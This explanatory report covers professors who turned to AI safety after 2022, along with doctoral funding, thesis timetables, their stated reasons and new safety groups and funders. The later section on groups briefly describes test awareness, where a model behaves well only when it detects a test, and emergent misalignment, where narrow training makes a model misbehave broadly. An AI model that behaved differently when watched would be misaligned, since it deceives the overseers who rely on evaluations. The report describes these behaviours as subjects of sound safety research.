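# Machine-learning professors who turned to AI alignment after 2022: their new safety groups, their students and the cost to earlier research

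## How does a university lab choose what to study?

AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems. From about 2022, a number of established professors of machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, turned to it, and some founded university groups to pursue it. Each of these professors runs a lab, which in computer science means a research group of one professor, a handful of doctoral students and perhaps a few researchers who already have doctorates. When the professor changes subject, the lab still has its students, grants and half-finished projects. How far and how fast a lab can change subject depends on who in it decides what to study and on when each decision becomes hard to reverse.

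Most of the work these professors took up falls under alignment, interpretability or evaluations. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. In U of T News' *Achieving alignment*, Michael Zhang, a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, gave the example of someone who asks a robot for coffee and also wants it not to break anything in the kitchen, but doesn't say so. A learning system is trained to optimize a number, and whoever writes the formula for that number tends to leave things out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "alignment" for a property that a system has to a greater or lesser degree, so the word can mean either the work or its result.

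Interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings or its training data. A large model computes its output from an input using millions or billions of numerical settings, and nobody can tell why it gave an answer just by reading them. Roger Grosse, a Toronto professor, and his students study influence functions, a technique for working out which training examples contributed most to a particular output.

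Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, especially where it could cause harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes a popular test of ability that sorts software tasks by how long they take a human professional, from seconds to hours, and measures how reliably a model completes them. Universities also build tests aimed directly at harm. Two Toronto doctoral students, Yangjun Ruan and Honghua Dong, worked with colleagues to simulate what might go wrong if a language model had access to someone's email and bank account. Casper and Mindermann caution that results from such artificial settings often don't carry over to real use.

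OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. One general model could now follow a typed instruction to do what many separate projects in natural language processing (the field that gets computers to handle human language) had set out to do. R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that ChatGPT wiped out "entire types of research, not just specific projects". Increasingly, the useful work left for university researchers was to study what the models themselves can do, where they fail and why, which is already close to evaluations and interpretability.

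### Who decides

A doctoral student is supervised by a professor, called the advisor, who usually pays the student from grants. *How do I pay for my Ph.D.?* (2021), a guide for computer science applicants, describes how this funding works in the United States and Canada. A professor proposes a project, and a government agency or a company funds it. Most of the money pays doctoral students to do much of the coding, experimenting, writing and thinking, and that work usually becomes their thesis. So a new student's first project is often one the advisor described to a funder before the student arrived.

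Advisors also influence which students join their labs. At the University of Victoria in Canada, they make the final decision on every eligible applicant. At Boston University, a departmental committee admits students, not individual professors, according to one professor's web page, *Prospective PhD Students*, though the page also invites applications from students who want to work with that professor in particular.

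How tightly pay ties a student to the advisor's subject varies a good deal between departments:

- Boise State University typically pays computing students from programme funds for their first year only, and requires them to identify a major advisor. After that a student needs other money, and an advisor's grant is the obvious place to look.
- Virginia Tech's *Funding opportunities* page gives a target of about six semesters of research assistantship and four of teaching assistantship over five years.
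- By the terms in Colorado State University's *Financial Support for Graduate Students*, new students start as research assistants only in exceptional situations, and the department commits to five years of support for doctoral students who make satisfactory progress.

When a student teaches for a semester, no grant has to cover their wages, so in principle they can research something for which their advisor has no money. An advisor's change of subject should therefore put less financial pressure on students in a department with plenty of teaching posts than it would at Boise State. This is an inference from the funding rules, and it doesn't account for the fact that students may simply want to work on whatever excites their advisor.

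At the end of the degree, the advisor has a strong say in what the student studies but doesn't decide alone. At the University of Toronto, a supervisory committee must approve the thesis topic, and the student must then pass an examination in the department and another run by the university's graduate school. Students also gain more say over time. The university's *Department of Computer Science Graduate Handbook* (2025) lists the ability to identify and rank lines of further research among the skills a candidate must develop. A student who dislikes the advisor's direction may also be able to change advisors. The policy in the University of Oregon's *Funding and Research Support* allows a doctoral student to move to another professor who is a better match.

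A university lab mostly studies what its professor has persuaded someone to fund, though the students' interests and skills also shape the work. An outside funder can therefore shift a lab to a new subject by offering money for it, without anyone ordering the change.

### What tenure protects

A tenured professor can change research subject without permission. In *Tenure*, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) defines a tenured appointment as one with no end date, which a university can terminate only for cause or in extraordinary circumstances, such as a financial emergency or the closing of a programme. The main purpose of tenure is to protect academic freedom. The AAUP's 1940 statement of principles, which many American universities have copied into their handbooks, entitles professors to full freedom in research and publication as long as they perform their other duties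 adequately. Only about 21 percent of the American academic workforce has tenure.

Tenure protects a professor's job but does not necessarily provide what a lab needs to run, as a dispute at Tufts University's medical school shows. Between 2016 and 2019 Tufts adopted policies that required tenured scientists to cover half of their salaries from outside research funding and to bring in enough grant money to keep their lab space. Eight professors who fell short lost pay, lab space or both, and sued. In March 2024 the highest court in Massachusetts held that nothing in the tenure documents guaranteed the lab space (Kafker, 2024, *Henry H. Wortis & others vs. Trustees of Tufts College*). It found the documents ambiguous on salary and wanted more evidence about what "economic security" meant for these professors. They have since won the lawsuit, according to a *Boston Globe* report relayed by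 TaxProf Blog's *This round to the profs, BUT??* (2026).

Medical schools rely unusually heavily on grants for salaries, and Kafker stressed that the meaning of economic security may differ between universities, or between schools within one university. The point about lab space probably applies more readily to machine learning. Professors in that field need computing much more than benches, and by the same reasoning tenure would guarantee neither computing nor student places unless the contract named them. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria told Quanta Magazine that anyone who wants to probe the new models has to work somewhere with a great deal of computing power.

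So a tenured professor who turns to safety risks failing to win the next grant or recruit the next few students, but keeps the job, while the students have no such job security.

### One student's timetable

For a student who enters with a master's degree from another university, Toronto's doctoral programme in computer science nominally lasts four years, with a limit of six. Under the handbook, such a student starting in September 2025 would have 28 months, until the end of 2027, to complete four half-courses. Together with the courses from the master's degree, these must span at least three of the department's four broad subject areas, so most of them would still count if the student changed research topic.

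Students begin research while taking courses. According to the University of Toronto's *Doctor of Philosophy (PhD)* page, a student presents a research project at the first meeting of the supervisory committee. For someone from outside the department, this can be work equivalent to a Toronto master's project. The student then takes a qualifying oral examination, typically within two sessions of that meeting, and must have a thesis topic approved within a year of passing, according to the 2025 version of the University of Toronto's *Computer Science PhD*. Toronto has three sessions a year, so a student whose first meeting is in August 2026 would typically take the examination by about April 2027 and need an approved topic by about April 2028.

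Students can change subject with fairly little loss until their committee holds them to a particular question. They lose a project, perhaps a paper, and some months of reading. Up to that point, the committee has asked only for evidence that they can do research.

Changing topics is harder once a student's topic has been approved. By then the student has defined a question, argued for its interest, reviewed the related literature and laid out a plan. A new topic would mean doing all of that again with about sixteen months of the nominal four years left. A newer edition of the University of Toronto's *Computer Science PhD* replaces the thesis topic at this stage with a "research vision", a looser phrase, but keeps the same deadline.

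The thesis proposal comes later still, typically 6 to 12 months before the departmental examination. Despite its name, it must include a draft of a substantial part of the dissertation and a description of the remaining work. A student on schedule submits it between the summer of 2028 and early 2029. Changing subject at that point means discarding most of a thesis. The six-year limit would give the student until August 2031 to finish a new one, but funding may run out sooner. A department with a five-year commitment, like Colorado State's, would have promised support only until the summer of 2030.

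The losses are inferred from the dates the rules set, but what happened after ChatGPT fits that inference reasonably well. Liam Dugan, then an early doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, told Quanta Magazine that students who had already started their dissertations had to change direction sharply. Nobody Dugan knew quit, though some stalled or became cynical. Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the same university, had his own crisis in 2020, when he realised that OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 might let him reproduce a student's five years of work in a month. He said that tenure helps at such a time and that some doctoral students formed support groups.

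*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) described an "existential crisis" among language researchers in general. The students furthest along may not have had the worst of it. *Has It All Been Solved?* (2023), from a language lab at the University of Michigan, expressed most concern for students who had only just begun, and offered 14 open research topics. *Defining a New NLP Playground* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2023) also judged that the new situation put doctoral students at a disadvantage, and proposed more than 20 directions large enough for a dissertation. Beginners and older students both had reason to worry, since a beginner did not know what to choose and a fourth-year student could lose work already done. This evidence is all testimony, and none of these authors counted how many students changed topic or measured how long it delayed them.

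An advisor's change of subject also affects students differently from ChatGPT, which undercut the old topics for everybody at once. When one professor turns to safety, the old topic may remain sound, and a student with an approved thesis can finish it, but the advisor is now reading and writing grants about something else. The effect should therefore depend on when a student joined the lab. Those who arrive after the change can start on the new subject without extra difficulty, but finding out whether they do would require data on students and their advisors.

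### What counts as a pivot

A pivot is a lasting change in the main subject of an established professor's research. The definition excludes new professors because they have no earlier programme to leave, and it requires a lasting change because a lab's grants and theses take years to turn over.

A university can gain a safety group without any of its professors changing fields, by hiring someone who already works on safety. The department's output changes and students gain another possible advisor, but no existing lab gives anything up. Any estimate of what earlier research lost in the move to safety must therefore exclude such hires.

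Relabelling is harder to spot. In the Toronto interview, Zhang divided alignment research into specification, interpretability, monitoring, robustness and governance, and under robustness mentioned Nicolas Papernot, a professor who "has been working on trustworthy machine learning". This division is reasonable, but under it a professor's existing work can count as alignment without the research changing. Adding the word "safety" to a lab page is therefore weak evidence of a pivot, and the methods and questions in the lab's papers are better evidence.

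A professor may take up a new subject only as a side project. Zhang also mentioned a paper in which Dami Choi, a doctoral student, and David Duvenaud, a Toronto professor, developed a method for checking that a company trained a model on the data it claims to have used. A reader could not tell from that paper alone whether it was a side project or the start of a new research programme, because the two look the same in the first year. Some years later, a reader can tell by checking whether most of the professor's new papers, grant proposals and student projects are on the new subject.

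## Which professors turned to AI safety, when and why?

Evidence that a professor has changed subject, and not just started a side project, must include the earlier subject, the current one and a date. Web pages, CVs and public statements give all three for eight people. The dates in the table mark the first clear public sign of an interest in safety, which may come months after a private decision and, in some cases, well before any safety research.

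| Professor | Earlier subject | New subject | First clear sign | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Murfet, Melbourne | Algebraic geometry, logic | Mathematics of how neural networks learn, with a view to safety | About 2020 | The pace of AI progress; a student's interest |
| Scott Aaronson, Texas at Austin | Quantum computing theory | Theoretical computer science for alignment | June 2022 | Impressive new models; problems that looked answerable |
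| Yoshua Bengio, Montreal | Deep learning | AI safety | 2023 | Risk of human extinction |
| Philip Torr, Oxford | Computer vision | Safety of generative models and agents; AI for science | 2023 | The group's methods were reaching real-world use |
| Boaz Barak, Harvard | Cryptography, complexity theory, foundations of machine learning | AI safety | 2023 | None on web page or CV |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell | Probability | Mathematics for alignment | December 2023 | The promise of AI, and the peril many see in it |
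| Yevgeny Liokumovich, Toronto | Geometry | Mathematical aspects of safety | 2026 | None on web page |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Mathematics | Safety work at OpenAI | 2026 | None in the written announcement |

Aaronson's case shows how long it can take to tell whether a change will last. In June 2022, his blog post *OpenAI!* announced a year's leave to work on the theory of AI safety. He planned to keep 30 percent of his time for his quantum computing centre, students and postdocs, and then return to quantum work full time. In a talk that November, he still called himself "a quantum computing person" (Aaronson, 2022). *Openness on OpenAI* mentions that the leave stretched to two years. In 2025, *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* announced a large grant to build an alignment group in Austin, where two doctoral students and several undergraduates had already started. Even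 now, alignment may be a second programme alongside his quantum work, since he has kept applying for quantum grants.

Levine's earlier research was on how large-scale patterns emerge from simple local rules, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Lionel Levine*. The first sign of his turn to AI safety was also some distance from research. It was a December 2023 talk, *Math (education) for AI safety*, about how to teach mathematics students heading for technology careers to think about the ethics of what they will build. Ten months later, in *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2024) proposed research directions. He used Activated Random Walk, a probability model in which wandering particles fall asleep and wake each other up, to illustrate what language models can and can't do. By 2025 he was co-writing work on how to compare the values that different language models display.

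Barak's turn to AI safety is well dated but unexplained. An older Kempner Institute biography, *Boaz Barak*, lists cryptography, computational complexity and the foundations of machine learning, but not safety. His CV lists several much earlier grants for cryptography, then a National Science Foundation grant on the safety of generative AI in 2023 and a post at OpenAI from January 2024. In fall 2025 he taught a Harvard graduate course on alignment and safety, *CS 2881R*, and began dividing his time between Harvard and OpenAI.

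Torr has only partly turned to AI safety. He became known for work in computer vision, the part of AI that interprets images, for example by recognising objects and reconstructing scenes in three dimensions, according to the Royal Society's *Professor Philip Torr FREng FRS*. His lab, the Torr Vision Group, now lists its two subjects as AI safety and AI for science. The safety work covers guardrails, explanations of model behaviour and red teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The science work aims to build systems that form hypotheses and run experiments with minimal human supervision, which is not really safety research. In 2025 the University of Oxford listed his interests as AI for science, AI safety and computer vision, in that order. A research fellow, Barez, leads the safety work.

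Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, has left his professorship to join OpenAI's safety team, according to mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026). He has no university lab to take with him, so his case is weak evidence of what happens to students and grants when a professor changes subject but stays at the university.

Six of the eight came from mathematics or theoretical computer science, probably more because such moves are easy to spot than because those fields produced more of them. Liokumovich, for example, now lists AI safety ahead of geometric analysis, metric geometry and low-dimensional topology, and is looking for graduate students to work on it. The change is much harder to see when a machine-learning professor gradually moves from robust classifiers to red teaming language models. Sam Bowman, a leader of NYU's Alignment Research Group (NYU, 2026),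 came from language research, and Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud came from machine learning. A table that admits only people whose subjects before and after differ sharply will tend to miss such cases.

### Safety researchers who did not pivot

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, is a prominent safety researcher, but he did not leave an earlier research programme to become one. He took up neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, through a course by the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to *Diary of a Doomer*, he chose the course out of curiosity while giving up on a career in music. Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that the lectures, which he watched in 2012, persuaded him that this new approach might produce superintelligent AI within a few decades. He was already worried about extinction when he went to Montreal to study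 under Bengio, before he became a professor, and other researchers later came to share his view.

Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, also brought an interest in AI safety to his first faculty job. In 2016, while a doctoral student at Stanford, he co-wrote a widely read list of open problems in the field. Berkeley already had a safety centre by the time he arrived, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, whose *Our People* page lists a doctoral student who started in 2017.

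This section leaves out other well-known professors for lack of evidence. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, turned to AI, but his public concern about it goes back well before 2022. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Max Tegmark* introduced him as a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and as the author of *Life 3.0*, which came out in 2017. This dates his advocacy but not any change in what his lab studies. Schmidt Sciences (2025), a nonprofit funder, named Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University as one of its safety grantees. The grant shows that Kolter works on safety, but it does not show what, if anything, he gave up to do so.

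Elad Hazan of Princeton is a more interesting omission. The funder Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over four years for course development, teaching and research by two of his doctoral students, Jennifer Sun and Xinyi Chen. The stated purpose was to help them explore moving their graduate work from optimization algorithms to alignment. The grant is not evidence that Hazan changed his own subject. Murfet, by contrast, says he began to think carefully about safety partly because his student Matthew Farrugia-Roberts was interested in it.

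Membership lists don't separate professors who turned to AI safety from those who started in it. The Future of Life Institute's AI Existential Safety Community has more than 60 faculty members, including Torr, Hazan, Tegmark, Krueger and Steinhardt. Many are assistant professors who may never have had another subject. The institute invites professors to join if they want funding for students or postdocs working on existential safety (the prevention of human extinction or a comparable disaster), so some may join as a first step in changing subject and others simply to fund a student.

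### Was it really "after ChatGPT"?

According to the table, Murfet and Aaronson moved before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the other six showed their first clear sign of moving afterwards. "After ChatGPT" describes reasonably well when the moves became visible, but it is a much weaker explanation of why they happened.

Both early movers were persuaded by work that came before ChatGPT. Aaronson's post credited GPT-3 and OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2. He wrote that he hadn't expected models this good by 2022, and that they made worrying about more general AI seem like prudence instead of science fiction. Murfet's path began in 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. He later read about scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and believed in them for some time without connecting them to any danger. Then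 a 2020 essay on where scaling might lead jolted him. Most of the mathematicians around him in Melbourne still thought deep learning was a fad.

Looking back years later, Krueger describes two changes in attitude that people often treat as one. Both began before ChatGPT. The first began in about 2020, when alignment started to catch on as a technical problem because it had become obvious that large language models had abilities that were hard to elicit on request. For a while, professors told students who wanted to work on alignment that it was a waste of time. Within a few years, nearly everyone in the field accepted the problem as real but still dismissed the idea that it could end in human extinction. The second change began in 2021 and grew stronger in 2022, as professors who had been in the field at least as long as Krueger began to tell him that they were seriously worried about extinction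 and to ask what to do.

Krueger was unusually well placed to notice worried colleagues, since they would naturally seek out someone who had been arguing the point for a decade, but for the same reason he would tend to overestimate how many there were. His own writing at the time was also less upbeat. In April 2023, Krueger (2023) complained in *Facing AI extinction* that many researchers played down the danger, and asked why more experts weren't speaking up. Both accounts could be true if the worried group had grown quickly but was still a minority, or was keeping quiet. He told the parliamentarians that researchers had long feared that raising the subject would hurt their careers.

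In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Krueger initiated a one-sentence statement, released on 30 May, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Bengio also signed, and the Center for AI Safety lists Torr as a signatory.

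If a professor first showed interest in safety in 2023, we therefore can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of seeing eminent colleagues say such things in public. When critics accused Aaronson, for example, of waiting until safety was respectable, he admitted it. He had kept his distance until he could point to real systems to justify the subject to anyone who objected. He thought he had principled reasons, since research programmes rarely succeed against decades of mainstream opposition, but allowed that this could be self-serving. For some professors, then, 2023 may be the year when it became professionally acceptable to act on a concern they already had. Barak's lag may simply reflect the months between writing a grant proposal and winning the grant.

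### What counts of papers can and can't add

The published literature also started growing well before ChatGPT. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) found 2,666 papers by searching two large scholarly databases for work on AI that used words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They read these and kept 383. The yearly number rose at an increasing rate from 2016, which they assume was partly because of the spread of deep learning.

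Their search closed on 1 November 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT came out, and concentrated on peer-reviewed work, which often takes most of a year to appear. It would therefore have missed most of the research that ChatGPT prompted, but it does show that professors had a growing field to join.

Growth in the number of AI safety papers can't show that any professors joined the field. If a field goes from 100 papers a year to 200, fifty established professors might each have switched and written two, a hundred new doctoral students might have written one each, or the people already there might have doubled their output. Relabelling makes the counts even harder to interpret. The largest group of papers in the review dealt with noise and outliers, which cause models to fail when their data are messy, and many machine-learning researchers had worked on this for years without calling it AI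 safety.

### Four explanations

According to Krueger, most entrants turned to alignment because it had become useful. A language model trained only to predict text has many abilities that it doesn't reliably use when asked. Alignment researchers had been working on reward modelling, in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the first is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This turned out to be a good way to make language models follow instructions, and companies could sell the result. Krueger had worked on the method early and was uneasy about its success, because he thought it did little to make AI trustworthy. On this view, people came for an interesting and valuable engineering problem, and most of them never took the risk of extinction seriously.

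Torr's stated reason is the closest to Krueger's explanation. His group writes that it became interested in safe and reliable deployment as its advances moved from theory into use. But usefulness explains the mathematicians' moves poorly. Levine and Liokumovich had no language models of their own to improve, and a better chatbot does not advance a probabilist's work in probability. Krueger's explanation may well hold for most of the field but not for the people in the table, who were included because their moves were large enough to see.

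Fear of catastrophe clearly matters for Bengio, who signed a statement saying so. For the others the evidence is less direct. Levine's abstracts attribute the belief in "great peril" to "many" without quite saying that he shares it. Torr signed the extinction statement, but his group's page gives deployment as the reason for its safety work, with fighting misinformation as an example. Both motives could easily be true of him. The signature and the page have different readers, so neither is conclusive evidence of why he changed his research.

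Aaronson's post suggests that fear of AI isn't enough to bring a researcher into safety without a question he can work on. He had known the arguments about AI risk since about 2005 but kept his distance because, even if they were right, he couldn't see anything useful to do. By 2022 he had become more hopeful about making progress, just as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had urged people to work on the problem for years, was concluding that humanity was almost certainly doomed. Aaronson had asked for a technical question, even a small one, on which he had an unusual angle. Paul Christiano, a former student of his, had helped to supply many such questions by bringing ideas from complexity theory into safety. One is how a weak checker can verify the work of a much stronger system, which complexity theorists have studied for decades.

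Ilya Sutskever and others at OpenAI also gave Aaronson an argument aimed at theorists. They told him that "we tried it and it worked" is good enough in ordinary AI research but not in safety, where it matters a great deal what one can prove. That would help to explain why so many mathematicians are in the table, since they could change subject and keep their methods. Aaronson told a reader who thought him too old for AI that he would be doing the same kind of theory as before, applied to a new domain.

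It is harder to judge how much money mattered, because professors seldom give it as a reason in public. Aaronson said that his decision wasn't mostly about money, and the timing of his research funding supports that. The grant for his Austin group, which Good Ventures puts at $1.65 million over three years, came about three years after he took up the subject. It can't have caused his interest, though it may well be why that interest lasted beyond his leave. When he announced the grant, he didn't know whether he could still get federal funding for quantum research. Levine has had $342,645 for alignment and safety, according to Open Philanthropy's *Cornell University AI Safety Research*.

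Much of the larger funding came too late to explain why professors moved in 2022 or 2023, but it could have had a large influence on who has moved since. Schmidt Sciences announced its safety programme in February 2025 and by July had awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects, or roughly $370,000 each. That July it also joined a coalition led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The coalition planned grants of up to $1.3 million per project, plus computing. OpenAI has since put money into the same institute's grants, as it announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

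The remaining explanation, that professors turn to studying models because they can no longer compete with companies at building them, is plausible and fits what language researchers said about the shock of ChatGPT. But it appears in none of the written reasons in the table, and it wouldn't apply to most of these people, who never tried to build large models. Aaronson, Barak and Tsimerman responded to the same imbalance differently, by going to work for OpenAI. Murfet describes a related worry. When Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo, Murfet imagined a machine doing his life's research in seconds for 30 cents of electricity, and found that he cared less about his old problems in pure mathematics. He was afraid of being overtaken by the technology itself, which more computing power for his lab would not have prevented.

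### How to tell the explanations apart

Asking professors now why they moved would be the obvious method, and not a very good one, because people tidy up their motives afterwards. Statements from the time are better, and Aaronson's is the fullest of these. Four kinds of record would be better still:

- **What they work on.** Someone drawn by usefulness should mostly study methods that make current products behave. Someone driven by fear of catastrophe should be willing to spend years on problems with no customer yet, such as how to supervise a system much more capable than its supervisors. The test is imperfect, since interpretability and red teaming serve both purposes.
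- **Rejected grant applications.** A funder could compare applicants who narrowly won a safety grant with those who narrowly lost. If the losers went back to their old subjects, money was doing much of the work. If they carried on with safety anyway, it wasn't. Schmidt Sciences and the UK institute should both have the necessary records.
- **Access to computing.** If professors turn to safety because they can't build competitive models, those whose universities buy large computing clusters should be slower to move than similar colleagues elsewhere.
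- **Dated drafts, reading lists and course plans.** These could show whether a professor who went public in 2023 had already started in 2021, as Krueger's account would predict, or only after trying ChatGPT.

The grant comparison seems the most promising, because luck partly decides who gets the money near the cut-off. It would still miss professors who never applied. Aaronson would have been one of them in 2022, as he started working on safety after Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, read Aaronson's replies to commenters on his blog and wrote to ask if he was serious.

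## What kinds of safety groups did universities found, and who pays?

Since 2022, universities and their professors have founded safety centres, institutes, labs and networks. What each group can do depends on the resources it controls, which its title doesn't reliably indicate. A group that can pay doctoral students for several years affects which theses they write. One that employs salaried researchers can produce papers without changing what any student works on. One that offers only money, computers or a building needs labs elsewhere to use them.

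### Centres that leave existing labs in place

Carnegie Mellon University's centre for Conceptual Research on Safe AI probably controls little besides money and a shared agenda. According to the centre's *Conceptual Research on Safe AI*, early safety research either dealt with the AI of its time, such as self-driving cars, or theorised about systems that didn't exist yet. Now that capable chatbots exist, researchers can run experiments on alignment. The centre's members welcome this, but think that people who study only current systems may miss problems that will come with later ones. They try to predict those problems.

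Research of this kind mostly takes people's time, so the centre needs much less computing than a lab that trains or tests large models. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds the centre. Members' doctoral students presumably remain in their ordinary degree programmes, and a professor could join and run the same lab as before. If so, membership is weak evidence of a turn to alignment, about as weak as the word "safety" on a lab page.

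The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research is far larger, but it also leaves existing labs in place. Governor Kathy Hochul announced it in January 2026 as a centre at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) reports initial funding of $30 million from donors and $25 million from the state. Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg, led the donors.

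When the centre launched on 10 November, Hochul presented it as a state-wide network of more than 80 scientists, who stay at their home institutions, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). Both interim directors come from outside Binghamton. Greg Morrisett is dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing is Columbia University's executive vice president for research. The scientists use computers from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private initiative. In August, Empire AI brought a $40 million supercomputer online for universities across the state, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026).

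So the centre controls money and access to computing, but not student places in the 80 or so labs. It may in time control a building too, since Pipe Dream, Binghamton's student newspaper, called the state's $25 million a capital investment. If the whole $30 million gift were divided among the scientists, each would get at most $375,000, about as much as one average grant from Schmidt Sciences' first safety programme.

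Many of the 80 researchers presumably worked on AI safety and security already, so 80 is not the number who changed fields. Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director* (2026) relayed Columbia's announcement, which described the centre as drawing on their expertise in those areas. The list of research areas also includes hardware security, privacy and formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification), all of which computer scientists worked on long before ChatGPT. The state also plans to recruit nationally, which would add new hires.

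New York expects the centre to evaluate the most advanced models independently and supply evidence for policy. Hochul said that the stakes were too high to take AI companies "at their word", and a new state safety law will require large developers to publish safety frameworks from January 2027. The state therefore has a clear use for evaluations by professors who join the network, but it may be less interested in their work on the mathematical limits of AI, which is also on the list.

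### Groups built around new researchers

Universities and research institutes have also added safety research by appointing early-career researchers. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, made three such appointments in two years, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). Jonas Geiping arrived in October 2023 and leads a large team working on safety and efficiency. Maksym Andriushchenko followed in September 2025 and Sahar Abdelnabi in October 2025. Both founded or lead groups working on safer AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

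Andriushchenko finished a doctorate in machine learning only in 2024, then took a postdoctoral post in Lausanne. The new group already has four doctoral students, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *AI Safety and Alignment*. They study agent alignment, evaluations, and how models generalise from their training data. All three leaders run their groups independently, so they control student places and staff, which Carnegie Mellon's and Binghamton's centres mostly don't.

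They also share a British government grant from the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's grant programme. It pays five researchers to work full time for two years on test awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its results will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use. The team plans to release measurement tools, data and ways of making models less sensitive to whether they are being tested. Because the grant pays full-time salaries, the project can start at once, without waiting for anyone to finish a thesis on something else.

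The University of Bonn has a smaller group, the mAI alignment lab. Florian Mai founded it on 1 January 2025 as a junior research group within the lab of Lucie Flek, an established professor. One of its projects concerns scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check themselves. The project aims to train a system to break a complex task into pieces small enough for a person to judge. Another project studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of examples makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations, and how to prevent this during training.

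The Bonn group has no open positions, so it probably reaches most students through teaching. It started a reading group in its second month, followed by a seminar on the ethics of artificial general intelligence and, in October 2025, a practical course on alignment. Students in Flek's lab or elsewhere at Bonn can therefore try the subject before choosing it as a thesis topic.

No established professor had to change fields to start the groups in Tübingen and Bonn, unlike New York University's alignment group, whose leader came from language research. But each post could have gone to someone in another field, and the research lost as a result won't show up in any existing lab's publication record.

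### Institutes outside the university

Some researchers have decided that this work is better done outside a university. Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Vaikuntanathan is also a cryptographer, and Kalai left OpenAI's safety staff to start the institute.

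RESI's *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence* takes the history of cryptography as its model. People once designed codes by trial and error, and patched them when someone broke them. Modern cryptography began when researchers defined "secure" precisely and built schemes that met the definition if certain mathematical assumptions held. The founders want to do the same for AI by specifying a safety property and then designing a mechanism whose guarantees they can analyse before anyone uses the system. They accept that testing finds failures, but point out that it can't show that a whole class of failures is absent.

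It is much less clear that the analogy holds. A cryptographer can say precisely what an eavesdropper must not learn, but people disagree about what a safe superintelligence should do. RESI's founders seem aware of this, since they count definitions and impossibility results as progress in their own right.

RESI plans working groups and a visitor programme, but it had not chosen the groups' topics or leaders when it described these plans. A visiting professor could presumably join a working group and keep a university post. The institute puts sharing ideas ahead of publishing first, and promises to help junior researchers get credit and build their careers. They will need that help, because a doctoral student or postdoc who shares a good idea early may have little to show when applying for jobs. According to its fundraising page, the nonprofit takes donations through a host charity, the Edward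 Charles Foundation.

Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields medallist whose move to OpenAI became public in July 2026, announced a similar venture in September. Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reported that he had co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and would be its scientific director. The institute will be in the San Francisco Bay Area, and its first full research semester is planned for January 2027. It will have seminars, guest lectures and working groups, as university mathematics departments do, but it has no university affiliation and will skip peer review when speed matters more. The article still calls Tsimerman a professor at the University of Toronto, so his break with the university may be less complete than it first seemed.

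Institutes like these can hire quickly and choose their own subjects, but they don't award doctorates, so they depend on universities to train the people they hire. They may also compete with universities for those people. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026, says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it pays "well above" academic norms. If a lab spends five years training a student in alignment, such an institute or a company may benefit most.

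### What the money buys

Schmidt Sciences mainly funded evaluations in its first round. *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced projects to develop practical, well-founded methods for testing large language models. The programme also offered computing through the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models through its programming interface, which lets researchers' software send a model thousands of questions automatically.

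Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI RFP* (2026) has a wider scope, asking for research that helps people understand, predict and control risks from the most advanced systems. An accompanying agenda sets the boundaries, though proposals needn't match any of its questions word for word. The money can pay for doctoral students, postdocs and other staff, and for the whole cost of a project, according to Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026). Advocacy for particular laws is out of scope. According to the call, successful applicants can also get computing, help from software engineers and credits for using companies' models.

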